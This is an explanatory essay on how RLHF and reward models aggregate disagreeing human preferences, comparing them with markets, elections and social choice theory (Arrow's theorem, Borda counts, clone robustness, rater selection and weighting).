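With the penalty, RLHF can do far worse. In a version of the example from Gölz and colleagues' proof, a chatbot answers requests for a dish with a full recipe, a list of ingredients or a poem. Out of 10,000 users, 9,998 gain 10 from the recipe, 1 from the list and nothing from the poem. The other two gain 10 from the poem and nothing from the rest. Suppose nearly all comparisons set the list or the poem against the recipe. The poem wins about 2.5 times in 10,000, because two users prefer it, and the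 list wins only about 2.2 times, so the reward model scores the poem higher. If the starting model almost never writes full recipes and the penalty keeps it that way, training can only shift it between lists and poems, and it shifts toward poems, even though the list would give users about 500 times as much in total.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of failure to a mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the starting model tends to write. The paper, whose subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", studies a form of RLHF that limits how extreme scores can be. When the two sets of answers match, this method's distortion grows only in proportion to $\beta$, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. A mismatch increases the distortion, but the paper's summary describes the increase as relatively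 moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

The result is a good reason for developers to collect comparisons of answers their own model writes. The limit that Gölz and colleagues found still applies, though, because RLHF is decent only relative to what single comparisons allow. When $\beta$ is 10, even the best method can guarantee no more than a fifth of the achievable welfare.

Actual losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. Brodkey and colleagues took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person for training, and measured welfare with ratings they had held back. Under Nash learning, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28. A method that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced it to 1.08. Coffee is a mild test, since a bad cup does little harm. But the improvement came from giving different results to people who want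 different things, as the bakery does by selling both rye and white bread.

### Asking raters for an amount

The problem in the three-user example also arises when one person makes several requests. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes a developer choosing between two AI models. One avoids a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100. The other gives slightly better answers to two other requests, worth 0.2 each. Comparisons favor the second model by two to one, even though its improvements total only 0.4.

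Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem generalizes the case. Two developers may agree on the better answer to every request but disagree about which requests matter most. Their comparisons are identical, so any training method that uses only comparisons picks the same model for both. If they prefer different models, at least one of them doesn't get the model they prefer. Bradley-Terry scores don't solve the problem, because they depend on how often an answer wins, and nearly everyone prefers an answer with a typo fixed, so that improvement wins about as often as removing dangerous advice. Most datasets also contain each pair only once, so they don't show how often a given rater would pick the winner.

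The researchers asked five raters how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. One of the high values, 6.34 on an adjusted scale, was for getting a proper answer about data structures instead of a spreadsheet error. A low value, 0.13, was for getting the more formal of two accurate answers about the nuclear family. The raters reported that naming an amount made each comparison take 6 to 10 percent longer.

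The payments in Whitfill and Slocum's study were hypothetical, unlike in the experiment where students might have had to give up TikTok for the sum they named. Whitfill and Slocum cite research finding that hypothetical and real payments don't differ greatly. For some labels, raters didn't use money and instead scored each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

A model trained on the amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56 percent less squared error than one trained only on comparisons. This shows that the amounts contain a consistent signal. It is weaker evidence that they measure what people care about, since training a model on amounts should make it better at predicting them.

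The training experiments compared two versions of direct preference optimization, which trains an AI model on labels without a separate reward model. One version used the amounts and the other used only the choices.

- In the first experiment, raters also said which of two models they preferred overall, where the models differed on three requests. Training on amounts favored the preferred model in 90 percent of 401 cases, and training on choices in 83 percent. The researchers had piloted several designs and expanded this one after promising results, so the gap may be somewhat flattering.
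- In the second, an existing reward model stood in for human raters. Training on amounts achieved a 50 percent higher average reward, but these simulated amounts were free of human error.
- In the third, with the human labels, the two versions favored the preferred answer about equally often, 51.6 and 51.1 percent of the time. When the researchers gave more weight to answers with higher stated amounts, the gap widened to 56.7 against 52.8 percent. Training on amounts did worse on matters of style.

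On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the win rate rose from 3.8 to 5.9 percent. The amounts helped mainly by directing training toward the cases that raters thought important, as the theory predicts, but the gains with human data were modest.

Whitfill and Slocum also divided each rater's amounts by how much those amounts varied, to put the five raters on a common scale. This is harmless when the target is one person's preferences, and Whitfill and Slocum interpret their target as the developer's preference. It would matter if the aim were to add up what different people want, because a blind user with large gains at stake in every comparison would count for no more than a user with little at stake in any. Equal budgets of voting credits have the same effect.

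### Two answers or a stopwatch

Developers could learn how strong people's preferences are without asking for amounts. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) models each person's preferences as a list of weights on the features of an answer, such as length or tone. It shows that one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest total welfare, which seems to contradict the chatbot example.

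The difference comes from Ge and colleagues' assumption that everyone's list of weights has the same overall length, so a person can care more than others about picture descriptions only if she cares less about something else. The comparisons must also cover every kind of trade-off between features. Then sighted users' weak interest in picture descriptions would show up as a stronger interest in other features.

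One comparison per person still isn't enough to measure how unequal the gains are. Ge and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about the form of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to measure this and to recover the full spread of preferences in the population. One graded comparison, in which raters respond only if their preference is strong, is also enough. Many datasets already include grades of this kind. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar result, also under such assumptions, when raters pick the best of three answers.

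The extra answers help only if developers record which comparisons came from the same rater, which many datasets omit, and train with a method other than RLHF. Gölz and colleagues show that the lower bound on RLHF's distortion does not fall when each rater supplies two or more comparisons, because RLHF pools the comparisons without regard to who made them.

The time a rater takes to choose also gives some information about strength of preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites psychological experiments in which people decided faster when their preference was stronger. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that response times often track the preference strength that models infer from choices alone.

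In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use this to estimate the average strength of preference. They assume that a rater's leaning drifts randomly, with a pull toward the option she prefers, until it reaches a threshold and she chooses. A stronger preference means a stronger pull and a faster choice. The choices alone, without their times, follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In the chatbot example, the blind user would decide almost four times as fast on average as the other two. By weighting each choice according to its speed, the researchers can recover the average strength of preference even when each anonymous rater makes only one choice.

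The method requires all raters to share the same threshold, because otherwise a cautious rater who double-checks everything would seem to have weak preferences. In tests on simulated data and on people's choices between smaller payments soon and larger ones later, it beat estimates based on choices alone. Chatbot answers are a harder case because they take time to read. A rater who takes forty seconds may be reading a long answer to the end rather than struggling to choose. The paper suggests an adjustment for time spent on anything but deciding, but the standard datasets for training language models don't yet record response times.

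## Whose preferences count, and with what weight

A channel could record exactly how strongly everyone feels and still count some people more than others. The *weight* it gives a person is how much the result would change if her preference changed and everyone else's stayed the same. A household that spends $200 a week at a supermarket has more weight in what the shop stocks than one that spends $50. A rater who labels 1,000 comparisons has roughly ten times the weight of one who labels 100. A single ballot almost never changes a large election, so voters' weight is easier to see when many similar people vote or stay home.

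### What a dollar is worth to the person spending it

An extra $100 matters less to someone who already has plenty. Economists often model this by letting well-being rise with the logarithm of income, so that every 10 percent raise adds the same amount of well-being, whether it takes a person from $20,000 to $22,000 or from $200,000 to $220,000. The textbook *Wellbeing* reports that this curve fits a range of surveys very well.

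Let $y$ be a person's income and $g$ the well-being she would gain from some option. Her willingness to pay, $p$, is the amount that leaves her exactly as well off with the option as without it:

$$\ln(y-p)+g=\ln y, \quad\text{so}\quad p=y\,(1-e^{-g})$$

A person's willingness to pay is therefore proportional to their income. For a 0.01 gain in well-being, someone with $20,000 would pay $199 and someone with $200,000 would pay $1,990. A channel that adds up dollars gives the richer person ten times the weight for the same gain.

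The gap between what rich and poor people would pay for the same small gain in happiness may be larger than logarithmic utility implies. *The Marginal Utility of Income*, by Richard Layard and colleagues, uses surveys from more than 50 countries to estimate how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. Its estimates of this elasticity run from 1.19 to 1.34, compared with 1 for logarithmic utility. At those rates, a person with ten times the income would pay 15 to 22 times as much for the same gain, rather than ten. The estimates assume that a happiness score of 7 out of 10 means the same to a rich respondent as to a poor one.

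Wealth can reverse the result in the chatbot example. When all three users were equally rich, the blind user would pay $10 for picture descriptions and the other two would pay $2 each to avoid them. If she instead had a quarter of their income, a dollar would be worth four times as much to her as to them in the logarithmic model, so she would pay only $2.50 for the same gain of 10. Option B would then win by $4 to $2.50, although A would still produce more total well-being.

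Wealth also matters in a shop with posted prices, though less visibly. If a baker raises the price of a rye loaf from $6 to $7, some customers will stop buying it because they need the dollar for something else, even if they like the bread as much as those who keep buying it.

Economists disagree about how unequal American spending is. The research firm Moody's Analytics estimates that the tenth of Americans with the highest incomes accounted for 45.8 percent of spending in 2025, while the government's survey of household spending puts their share at 22.9 percent in 2024 (Bloomberg, in Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Moody's infers spending by estimating what each income group saves and treating the rest of its after-tax income as spent. The government asks households what they bought, but people forget purchases, and the richest are the most reluctant to answer.

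The economist Antoine Levy points out that the top tenth probably receives 30 to 37 percent of income after taxes and benefits. Richer people also save more of their income, so their share of spending must be lower than that, which makes the Moody's figure hard to believe. *Have U.S. consumers gone "K-shaped"?* (Horwich, 2026) describes an experimental official measure that fills some of the survey's gaps and gives 25.7 percent for 2023, slightly less than in 2000. *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility* (Hoham and Yang) uses a method close to Moody's and finds that the top fifth's share rose from 53 percent in the 1990s to 57 percent since 2020.

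Even by the lowest estimate, households' weights are far from equal. In that estimate, the top tenth does 22.9 percent of the spending, so its households have on average 2.3 times the weight of the average household. The bottom half does less than 30 percent in the same survey, so its households have on average less than 0.6 times that weight. A household in the top tenth therefore has, on average, more than 3.8 times the weight of one in the bottom half.

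### What firms invent, and for whom

Spending also influences which new products firms develop. *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations* (Jaravel, 2019) used barcode records to compare the prices that richer and poorer Americans paid between 2004 and 2015. Prices rose 0.66 percentage points a year faster for the poorest fifth of households than for the richest fifth, which adds up to more than 7 percent over the period. The gap was 0.88 points a year after counting the benefit of new products. Across all household purchases, including those without a barcode, it was 0.37 points.

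Jaravel traces much of this gap to growth in the spending of well-off households. Firms introduce new products where demand is growing, and the extra competition pushes down the prices of similar existing products. To test whether demand was the cause, Jaravel looked at changes in the size of groups such as regions and age groups. When a group grows, demand for what it usually buys grows too, regardless of any changes in the products themselves. Each extra percentage point of growth in demand lowered inflation for existing products by 0.42 percentage points. High demand that was no longer growing didn't have this effect. A large group of poorer shoppers with flat spending may therefore attract less innovation than a smaller group whose spending is rising.

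An older view, which Jaravel associates with the economist Joseph Schumpeter, is that firms invent for the rich first and everyone else benefits later. Organic food partly supports this view. Organic spinach cost 60 percent more than ordinary spinach in 2004 but only 7 percent more in 2015, so poorer shoppers could more easily afford it. But most people on food stamps don't buy organic food, and they received smaller benefit increases because cheaper organic food held down the price index that the government uses to adjust their benefits.

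Income differences between countries are much larger than those among American shoppers, and they matter a great deal in drug development. *Disease foci of pharmaceutical research and development* (Malan, Lasseur and colleagues, 2024) reports that 37 of the 850 new medical products that reached the market from 2000 to 2011 (4.4 percent) were for neglected diseases, which include malaria, tuberculosis and many parasitic infections. These diseases caused 10.5 percent of the world's ill health, measured in healthy years of life lost. Only four of the 37 products were new chemical compounds.

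More recent figures are similar. In *Rethinking pharmaceutical development*, Sullivan (2025) counts 13 American approvals for tropical diseases, malaria and tuberculosis since 2008, and more than 1,000 for other conditions. Sullivan works for a nonprofit drug developer and has a stake in the argument, but the examples are easy to check. About 6 million people have Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart, and the two drugs for it date from 1965 and 1971.

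According to *Profits First, Health Second*, about a billion people have neglected tropical diseases, and at most 446 million have a rare, or "orphan", disease. Yet in 2021 drug companies spent about $100 on research per person with a rare disease and $0.58 per person with a neglected one. Many patients with rare diseases live in countries where insurers or governments can pay high prices, and laws such as the US Orphan Drug Act increase the reward for developing drugs for them.

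The companies' $580 million was only 14 percent of that year's research money for neglected diseases. Most of the rest came from governments and charities, so without them there would probably have been even fewer new products. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) puts the total at $4.17 billion in 2023, nearly $650 million below its 2018 peak.

### Equal ballots and unequal turnout

Election law usually gives each voter one ballot regardless of income, but ballots can still differ in weight. California had 39.5 million people at the 2020 census and Wyoming had 577,000, and each elects two US senators, so a Wyoming resident has 68 times as much representation in the Senate as a Californian.

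Uneven turnout makes the weights more unequal. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2024 Presidential Election Voting and Registration Tables Now Available* (2025) reports that 65.3 percent of voting-age citizens voted in 2024. In PRRI's *Breaking Down the Differences Between Voters and Non-Voters in the 2024 Election*, 58 percent of voters had incomes of $100,000 or more, compared with 27 percent of non-voters, while 16 percent of voters had incomes below $50,000, compared with 42 percent of non-voters. Judging by each group's share of all Americans in the survey, people in the higher-income group were about twice as likely to have voted as people in the lower-income group.

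Older people also vote more. In the 2020 election, the Census Bureau found turnout of 76 percent among citizens aged 65 to 74 and 51 percent among those aged 18 to 24. Researchers at Tufts University estimate that 47 percent of citizens under 30 voted in 2024.

These gaps matter when people who stay home want different things from people who vote, and historical changes in who votes suggest that they often do. Australian states made voting compulsory at different times between 1915 and the early 1940s. In a 2013 paper, Anthony Fowler found that wealthy Australians had voted much more than working-class ones before the change. He compared states that had adopted the rule with states that hadn't yet, and estimated that it raised turnout by 24 percentage points and Labor's vote share by 7 to 10 points. Australia's spending on pensions also rose relative to other countries, though one country's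 experience is weaker evidence than a comparison of several states.

American states gave women the vote in different years before a constitutional amendment extended it nationwide in 1920. The economist Grant Miller reported in 2008 that local public health spending rose by about a third soon after a state's suffrage law. The money paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns, and child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent. Child deaths fell only from infectious diseases that better hygiene helps prevent, which fits Miller's explanation better than the possibility that states that gave women the vote early were improving in general.

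Brazilians choosing a legislator once had to write a name or number on a paper ballot. Officials threw out a large share of the ballots as blank or invalid, many of them from people who could barely read. Electronic machines let voters type a number, see the candidate's photograph and confirm. In the 1998 election, only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters received the machines. In a 2015 paper, the economist Thomas Fujiwara compared municipalities just above and just below that threshold and found that the machines increased valid votes by more than a tenth of all ballots cast. As states switched to the machines, their spending shifted toward health care. Fewer babies were born underweight to less educated mothers, with no such change among more educated mothers.

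All three changes gave weight to people whose preferences had counted for little or nothing, and government spending moved toward things they were likely to need. The Brazilians had gone to the polls and tried to vote, so indifference can't explain why their ballots hadn't counted, though people who stay home may care less about the result.

### Whether governments follow the average voter

People who vote in equal numbers may still have unequal influence between elections. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed changes in national policy that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among middle-income people and among people at the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed it and whether the change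 happened within four years.

A proposal had about an 18 percent chance of becoming policy when one in five affluent people supported it, and about a 45 percent chance when four in five did. Support among middle-income people made almost no difference once Gilens and Page accounted for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups.

Critics objected that affluent and middle-income Americans usually want the same things. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) reported that majorities of both groups took the same side on about nine proposals in ten. On the 185 proposals where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and middle-income Americans 47 percent. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that when two groups' opinions rise and fall together, the method Gilens and Page used tends to understate the influence of middle-income Americans.

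Gilens and Page distinguish getting what one wants from having influence. If middle-income people get their way because the affluent happen to agree with them, they could lose out when the two groups disagree. The near-even split on disputed proposals doesn't settle whether middle-income people have influence. Most proposals fail whatever the public thinks, so a group with no influence would still "win" whenever it opposed one of those.

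The study is reasonable evidence that affluent Americans have more influence than others, but weak evidence that the average voter has none. It also can't show how much influence the very rich have, since someone at the 90th percentile is more likely to be a well-paid engineer than a billionaire.

### Who the raters are

A chatbot's developer decides whom to hire as raters, what to ask them and whose labels to keep, and no law entitles anyone to be a rater. For InstructGPT, the 2022 system that led to ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. Almost three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Most comparisons had only one rater.

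InstructGPT's researchers acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study" (quoted in Coyne 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). They wrote the raters' instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They tested applicants beforehand, partly on whether they agreed with the researchers' own labels at least 75 percent of the time.

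Screening raters by whether they agree with the researchers can remove a point of view before training begins. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants prefer short answers and 40 prefer detailed ones. If the researchers prefer short answers and test applicants on comparisons between the two, the 40 will fail. The raters they hire will then agree with each other, and the labels won't show that 40 applicants preferred detailed answers.

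In its early research, by contrast, Anthropic mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and it didn't select them by how often they agreed with the company's labels. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual sources of raters as online work platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork and companies such as Scale AI. Nothing about recruiting workers this way makes them resemble a chatbot's users.

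Small pools miss small groups even when raters are chosen at random. If one user in a hundred is blind, a random sample of 40 raters has a 67 percent chance of including no blind people. A sample of 1,500 would include about 15.

PRISM, a 2024 dataset by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries had with 21 language models. Part of the sample matches the populations of Britain and the United States on characteristics such as age and sex. Participants scored the models' answers from 1 to 100 and described themselves and their values, so researchers can see who preferred what. Kirk and colleagues found that which models ranked higher depended on which people were asked.

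In 2025, researchers led by a team at Meta released Community Alignment, a dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. They found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. Even carefully chosen raters can't show that they want something different if the answers they compare are nearly alike.

Some developers have meanwhile sought out experts. OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical answers, uses grading criteria written by 262 physicians. In September 2025, xAI laid off about 500 of its general-purpose raters and announced a tenfold increase in specialists. A panel of physicians doesn't resemble the public, but whether that is a defect depends on the panel's task.

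### What a rater is there to do

Coyne distinguishes three roles for a rater. The first is to extend the designers' judgment to cases they have no time to consider. A rater in this role tries to answer as the designers would, and they have good reason to overrule her if she gets it wrong. InstructGPT's raters mostly had this role. A representative pool of raters would serve no purpose here, because the best rater is the one who thinks most like the designers.

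A rater can also supply evidence that the developers lack. To check whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a drug, they need raters who know about drugs. A varied pool still helps with some factual questions, because people are often better than outsiders at foreseeing how something might harm them. A blind rater, for example, may notice that an answer is useless without a description of the picture. For this purpose, including some blind raters matters much more than matching their share of the pool to their share of the population.

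If a developer wants to know what a community thinks, such as whether its members find a song lyric offensive, the straightforward method is to ask a representative sample, as a pollster would. Disagreement is then part of the answer, and a developer who removes raters for disagreeing with the majority loses some of the information it set out to collect.

In Coyne's third role, raters hold authority. The developer has reason to follow their decision because of who they are, even if it believes they are mistaken, much as a government follows a legislature. An individual contractor lacks this authority, but Coyne argues that a group could acquire it if the developer chose the members at random or to represent the population, and agreed to be bound by their decisions.

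Suppose 70 of 100 raters find a lyric acceptable and 30 find it offensive. If their job is to extend the judgment of designers who find it acceptable, the 30 have made mistakes. If their labels are evidence of public opinion, about 30 percent of people object, and the developer should train on that number instead of rounding it down to zero. If the raters have authority to decide, the developer needs a fair rule for settling the disagreement. Majority rule is the usual choice, but it is easier to defend when the 30 have a good chance of being in the majority on other questions.

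The standard method described earlier, which treats raters as interchangeable and disagreement as noise, suits extending designers' judgment and answering some factual questions, but it suits the other purposes badly. Coyne also argues that extension and authority are incompatible, because raters can't represent the public independently if the company selects them for agreeing with it. A company that advertises its raters as representatives of the public but selects them this way would appear to have handed over responsibility that it still holds.

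Coyne recommends different raters for different questions. A company may reasonably decide for itself whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral. For political controversies, such as whether the chatbot should take a position on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer, Coyne favors giving raters authority. This is plausible but incomplete, because somebody has to sort the questions into types and decide how much each set of labels counts in training. Coyne acknowledges the weighting problem and suggests applying the same three roles to it. Until developers hand over the weighting decision too, they control how much authority their raters have.

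### Asking the public

Some developers have invited the public to help write the rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on principles for a chatbot and to propose their own. The participants cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. Researchers removed duplicates, combined similar ideas and edited the results into a list of principles. This list overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic had written. An AI model trained on the public's list did about as well in language and mathematics as one trained on the company's list, and showed less social bias in tests.

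This experiment is known as Collective Constitutional AI. In Coyne's terms, the public held some authority over the principles, and the AI model that applied them extended the public's judgment instead of the company's. But Anthropic had agreed only to an experiment, and in 2026 it uses a constitution it wrote itself.

In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The rankings mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI decided whether to revise the Spec, changing some passages and leaving others as they were.

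There are better ways to select people. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing from citizens' assemblies, which choose ordinary people by lottery while matching the population on traits such as age and region. They also suggest that people affected by an AI system could elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Coyne finds that representative datasets are still relatively rare in 2026 because labels are expensive and developers rely heavily on online workers.

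### How the weights can change

The weights in a market follow from wages, inheritance, property law and taxes, and nobody sets them directly. A government can correct for them in its own decisions by multiplying each person's gains and losses in dollars by a number that is higher for poorer people, as Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) explains. In the chatbot example, multiplying the blind user's $2.50 by four gives $10, and A wins again.

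The report recommends limiting the multipliers to between 0.2 and 5, so that effects on the very poor don't outweigh everything else. The multiplier reaches 5 at an income of about $14,000 after taxes and benefits, and 0.2 at about $140,000. A dollar therefore counts 25 times as much for someone at the lower income as for someone at the higher one, which is close to the range that Layard and colleagues' surveys imply. The Biden administration included such weights in its guidance to federal agencies, and the Trump administration withdrew them in 2025.

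A bakery can't treat a poor customer's $2.50 as $10, because it would still have only $2.50 to pay for flour. The weight a market gives to each person's preferences changes when money changes hands, through taxes and benefits or through rewards for serving people who can't pay. For example, the US government gives companies that develop drugs for certain neglected diseases a voucher for faster review of another drug. They can sell the voucher for about $100 million. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) suggests that prices would better reflect what people value if everyone had the same basic income.

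Changes to the weights in an election usually need the approval of politicians who won under the old ones, and those politicians can misjudge the effects. Queensland's conservative government made voting compulsory for the 1915 election, partly because it thought Labor was better at getting its supporters to the polls, and then lost to Labor.

A developer can change raters' weights with a line of code. If older people make up 20 percent of a chatbot's users but supply only 10 percent of the comparisons, the developer can count each of their comparisons twice and every other comparison as 0.89, which raises their share to 20 percent. To do this, the developer must have recorded who made each comparison, and it can't reweight a group with no raters. The developer can also undo the change without telling anyone. Economists can use sales records to study weights in a market, and governments publish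 turnout figures, but a chatbot's users can learn whose ratings shaped it only if the developer tells them.

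## What impossibility theorems say about combining preferences

Giving people equal weight doesn't settle what a group should choose when its members disagree. Suppose three town councillors, each with one vote, must choose among a park, a library and a road.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Park | Library | Road |
| Ben | Library | Road | Park |
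| Chloe | Road | Park | Library |

When the council votes on two projects at a time, the park beats the library, the library beats the road, and the road beats the park, each by two votes to one. Each member has a consistent ranking, but the majority doesn't. Economists call this a *Condorcet cycle*, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it. Whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the winner. If the council first votes between the park and the library and then puts the winner against the road, it builds the road. If it starts with the library and the road, it builds the park.

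If all rankings are equally likely, three voters produce a cycle among three options 5.6 percent of the time, and a very large electorate does so about 8.8 percent of the time. As the number of options grows, the chance of a cycle somewhere among them approaches certainty. Real opinions are less random. If the three projects differed only in cost, and each member preferred whichever was closest to her ideal budget, no cycle could occur. But a chatbot can answer the same request in an enormous number of ways, and those answers differ in many respects at once.

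### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether any rule could do better than majority voting. In its standard modern form, his theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He proved that no such rule can meet all five of these conditions:

- **Any rankings allowed.** The rule gives a result however people rank the options.
- **Consistency.** The group ranking covers every pair and contains no cycles. If the park is above the library and the library is above the road, the park is above the road.
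- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers the park to the library, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's ranking of the park and the library depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of the road.
- **No dictator.** There is no one person whose preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else wants.

The council's cycle is the core of a short proof. A set of people is *decisive* if the group always adopts any preference they all share. By unanimity, the set of all people is decisive. We split a decisive set into two parts and give the first part Ana's ranking, the second Ben's, and everyone outside the set Chloe's. Both parts prefer the library to the road, so the group must too.

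If the group also prefers the park to the road, it sides with the first part against everyone else. If it doesn't, it must rank the library above the park to be consistent, which only the second part wants. Either way, a smaller set prevails over everyone else on one pair. Independence means this set would prevail on that pair whatever people thought of the third option, and a further step extends this to every pair. Repeating the split eventually leaves a decisive set of one person, who is a dictator.

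The theorem shows that each rule breaks at least one condition, not that all rules are equally bad. Majority voting between pairs breaks consistency, and most election rules break independence. In Florida in 2000, for example, George W. Bush beat Al Gore by 537 votes while Ralph Nader received more than 97,000, and Gore would probably have won the state if Nader hadn't run.

Arrow's theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings. If people could report on a shared scale how much they would gain from each option, a rule could add up the gains and meet versions of all five conditions. Prices, votes and rater labels don't supply such a scale.

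### The voting rule inside a reward model

When raters disagree, fitting a reward model combines their preferences into one ranking of answers, as an election rule would. Halpern and colleagues explain that if the reward model can give each answer any score, the standard Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which is how often each one wins against the other sampled answers.

Suppose five raters compare three answers. Three of them prefer A to B and B to C. The other two prefer B to C and C to A. If they compare every pair equally often, the answers win these shares of their comparisons:

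| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to B, but B has the higher average because it wins every comparison with C. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.3 above A and C about 1.2 below A. If the raters had compared only A and B, A would have scored higher.

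The proof takes a few lines. At the best fit, raising or lowering any one score slightly leaves the total error unchanged. This happens only if, for each answer $y$, the win rate that the scores predict equals the win rate in the data:

$$\text{actual win rate of } y \;=\; \text{average over } z \text{ of } \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_y-r_z)}}$$

Here $z$ stands for the sampled answers, including $y$ itself, which counts as a tie. The right-hand side increases with the score $r_y$, so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher score.

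The argument requires finite scores. If every rater put C last, fitting would lower C's score without limit. Developers can prevent this with a small penalty on extreme scores, which does not change the order by win rate.

Choosing B may be reasonable, since two raters think A is the worst answer and none thinks B is. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favors broadly acceptable answers over ones that a narrow majority likes best. Critics of the method reply that it rewards bland answers.

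The role of C is harder to defend. Suppose the two raters in the minority changed their minds only about C and moved it to last place, ranking B first and A second. All five raters would still have the same preferences between A and B. But A would now win 80 percent of its comparisons and B 70 percent, so A would score higher. This violates Arrow's independence condition.

Discarding minority choices as noise can also change the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers do this, keeping only the majority's choice for each pair. The fitted ranking then follows a different voting rule, the *Copeland rule*, which counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins. A beats both B and C by three to two, so it comes first.

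### Nearly identical answers

A chatbot often produces many versions of the same answer, so the ranking of answers can depend heavily on which ones are sampled. Suppose the five raters see four versions of A, four of B and one of C, and treat versions of the same answer as ties. A then wins 56 percent of the time and B 51 percent. If the chatbot produces two more paraphrases of C, A still wins 56 percent of the time, but B wins 60 percent. B overtakes A because B always beats C, and the sample now contains more copies of C.

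Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit has this weakness in general. They also demonstrate it in an experiment where an AI model wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated the raters, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original descriptions scored those about romance highest. A model trained after the researchers added near-duplicates scored those about art highest.

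Their repair gives less weight to answers that resemble other answers. It places possible answers in a space where similar ones are close together, and weights each sampled answer by the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other sampled answer. If the space is a square with sampled answers at three corners, the weights are 37.5, 25 and 37.5 percent. Adding a fourth answer very close to the third leaves the first two with 34 and 24 percent, and the two near-duplicates share the remaining 42 percent. These weights barely changed the scores in the Paris test.

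Procaccia and colleagues built the test to show the problem and draw no conclusion about how often it occurs in real training data. The fix also depends on how the developer measures similarity. "This mushroom is safe to eat" and "this mushroom is not safe to eat" differ by one word, so a crude measure would treat them as near-duplicates.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

The Borda count at least satisfies unanimity, because an answer that everyone prefers to another also has a higher win rate. But a real reward model can't give every answer whatever score fits best, because it calculates scores from features of the text so that it can score answers no rater has seen. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this restriction can make a reward model reverse a preference that every rater shares.

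Suppose a reward model scores answers using only a fixed weighted sum of their detail and warmth. Two of three raters value detail and warmth equally, while the third dislikes detail and doesn't care about warmth.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to each of the first two raters | Value to the third rater | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 1.40 |
| X | 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.94 |
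| Y | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.468 |
| Z | 0.99 | 1.02 | 2.01 | −0.99 | 0.464 |

The first two raters rank W over X over Y, and the third ranks them in reverse. The best fit to these three answers gives detail a weight of about 0.47 and warmth zero, because detail alone accounts for the pattern of wins. Z is slightly warmer and slightly less detailed than Y, so all three raters prefer Z to Y, but the reward model gives Z a lower score.

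More data does not necessarily correct the reversal. Ge and colleagues' proof uses a similar arrangement, in which every answer has a near-copy and raters compare every pair. The reversal remains because the two answers in the unanimous comparison differ only slightly in their features, so ranking them wrongly adds little to the total error. Their theorem covers the Bradley-Terry fit and a broad family of similar methods.

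Large groups of raters are rarely unanimous, so the practical damage may be small. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, argue that the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Agreement among a few principles is common. A reward model with this flaw could prefer an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another.

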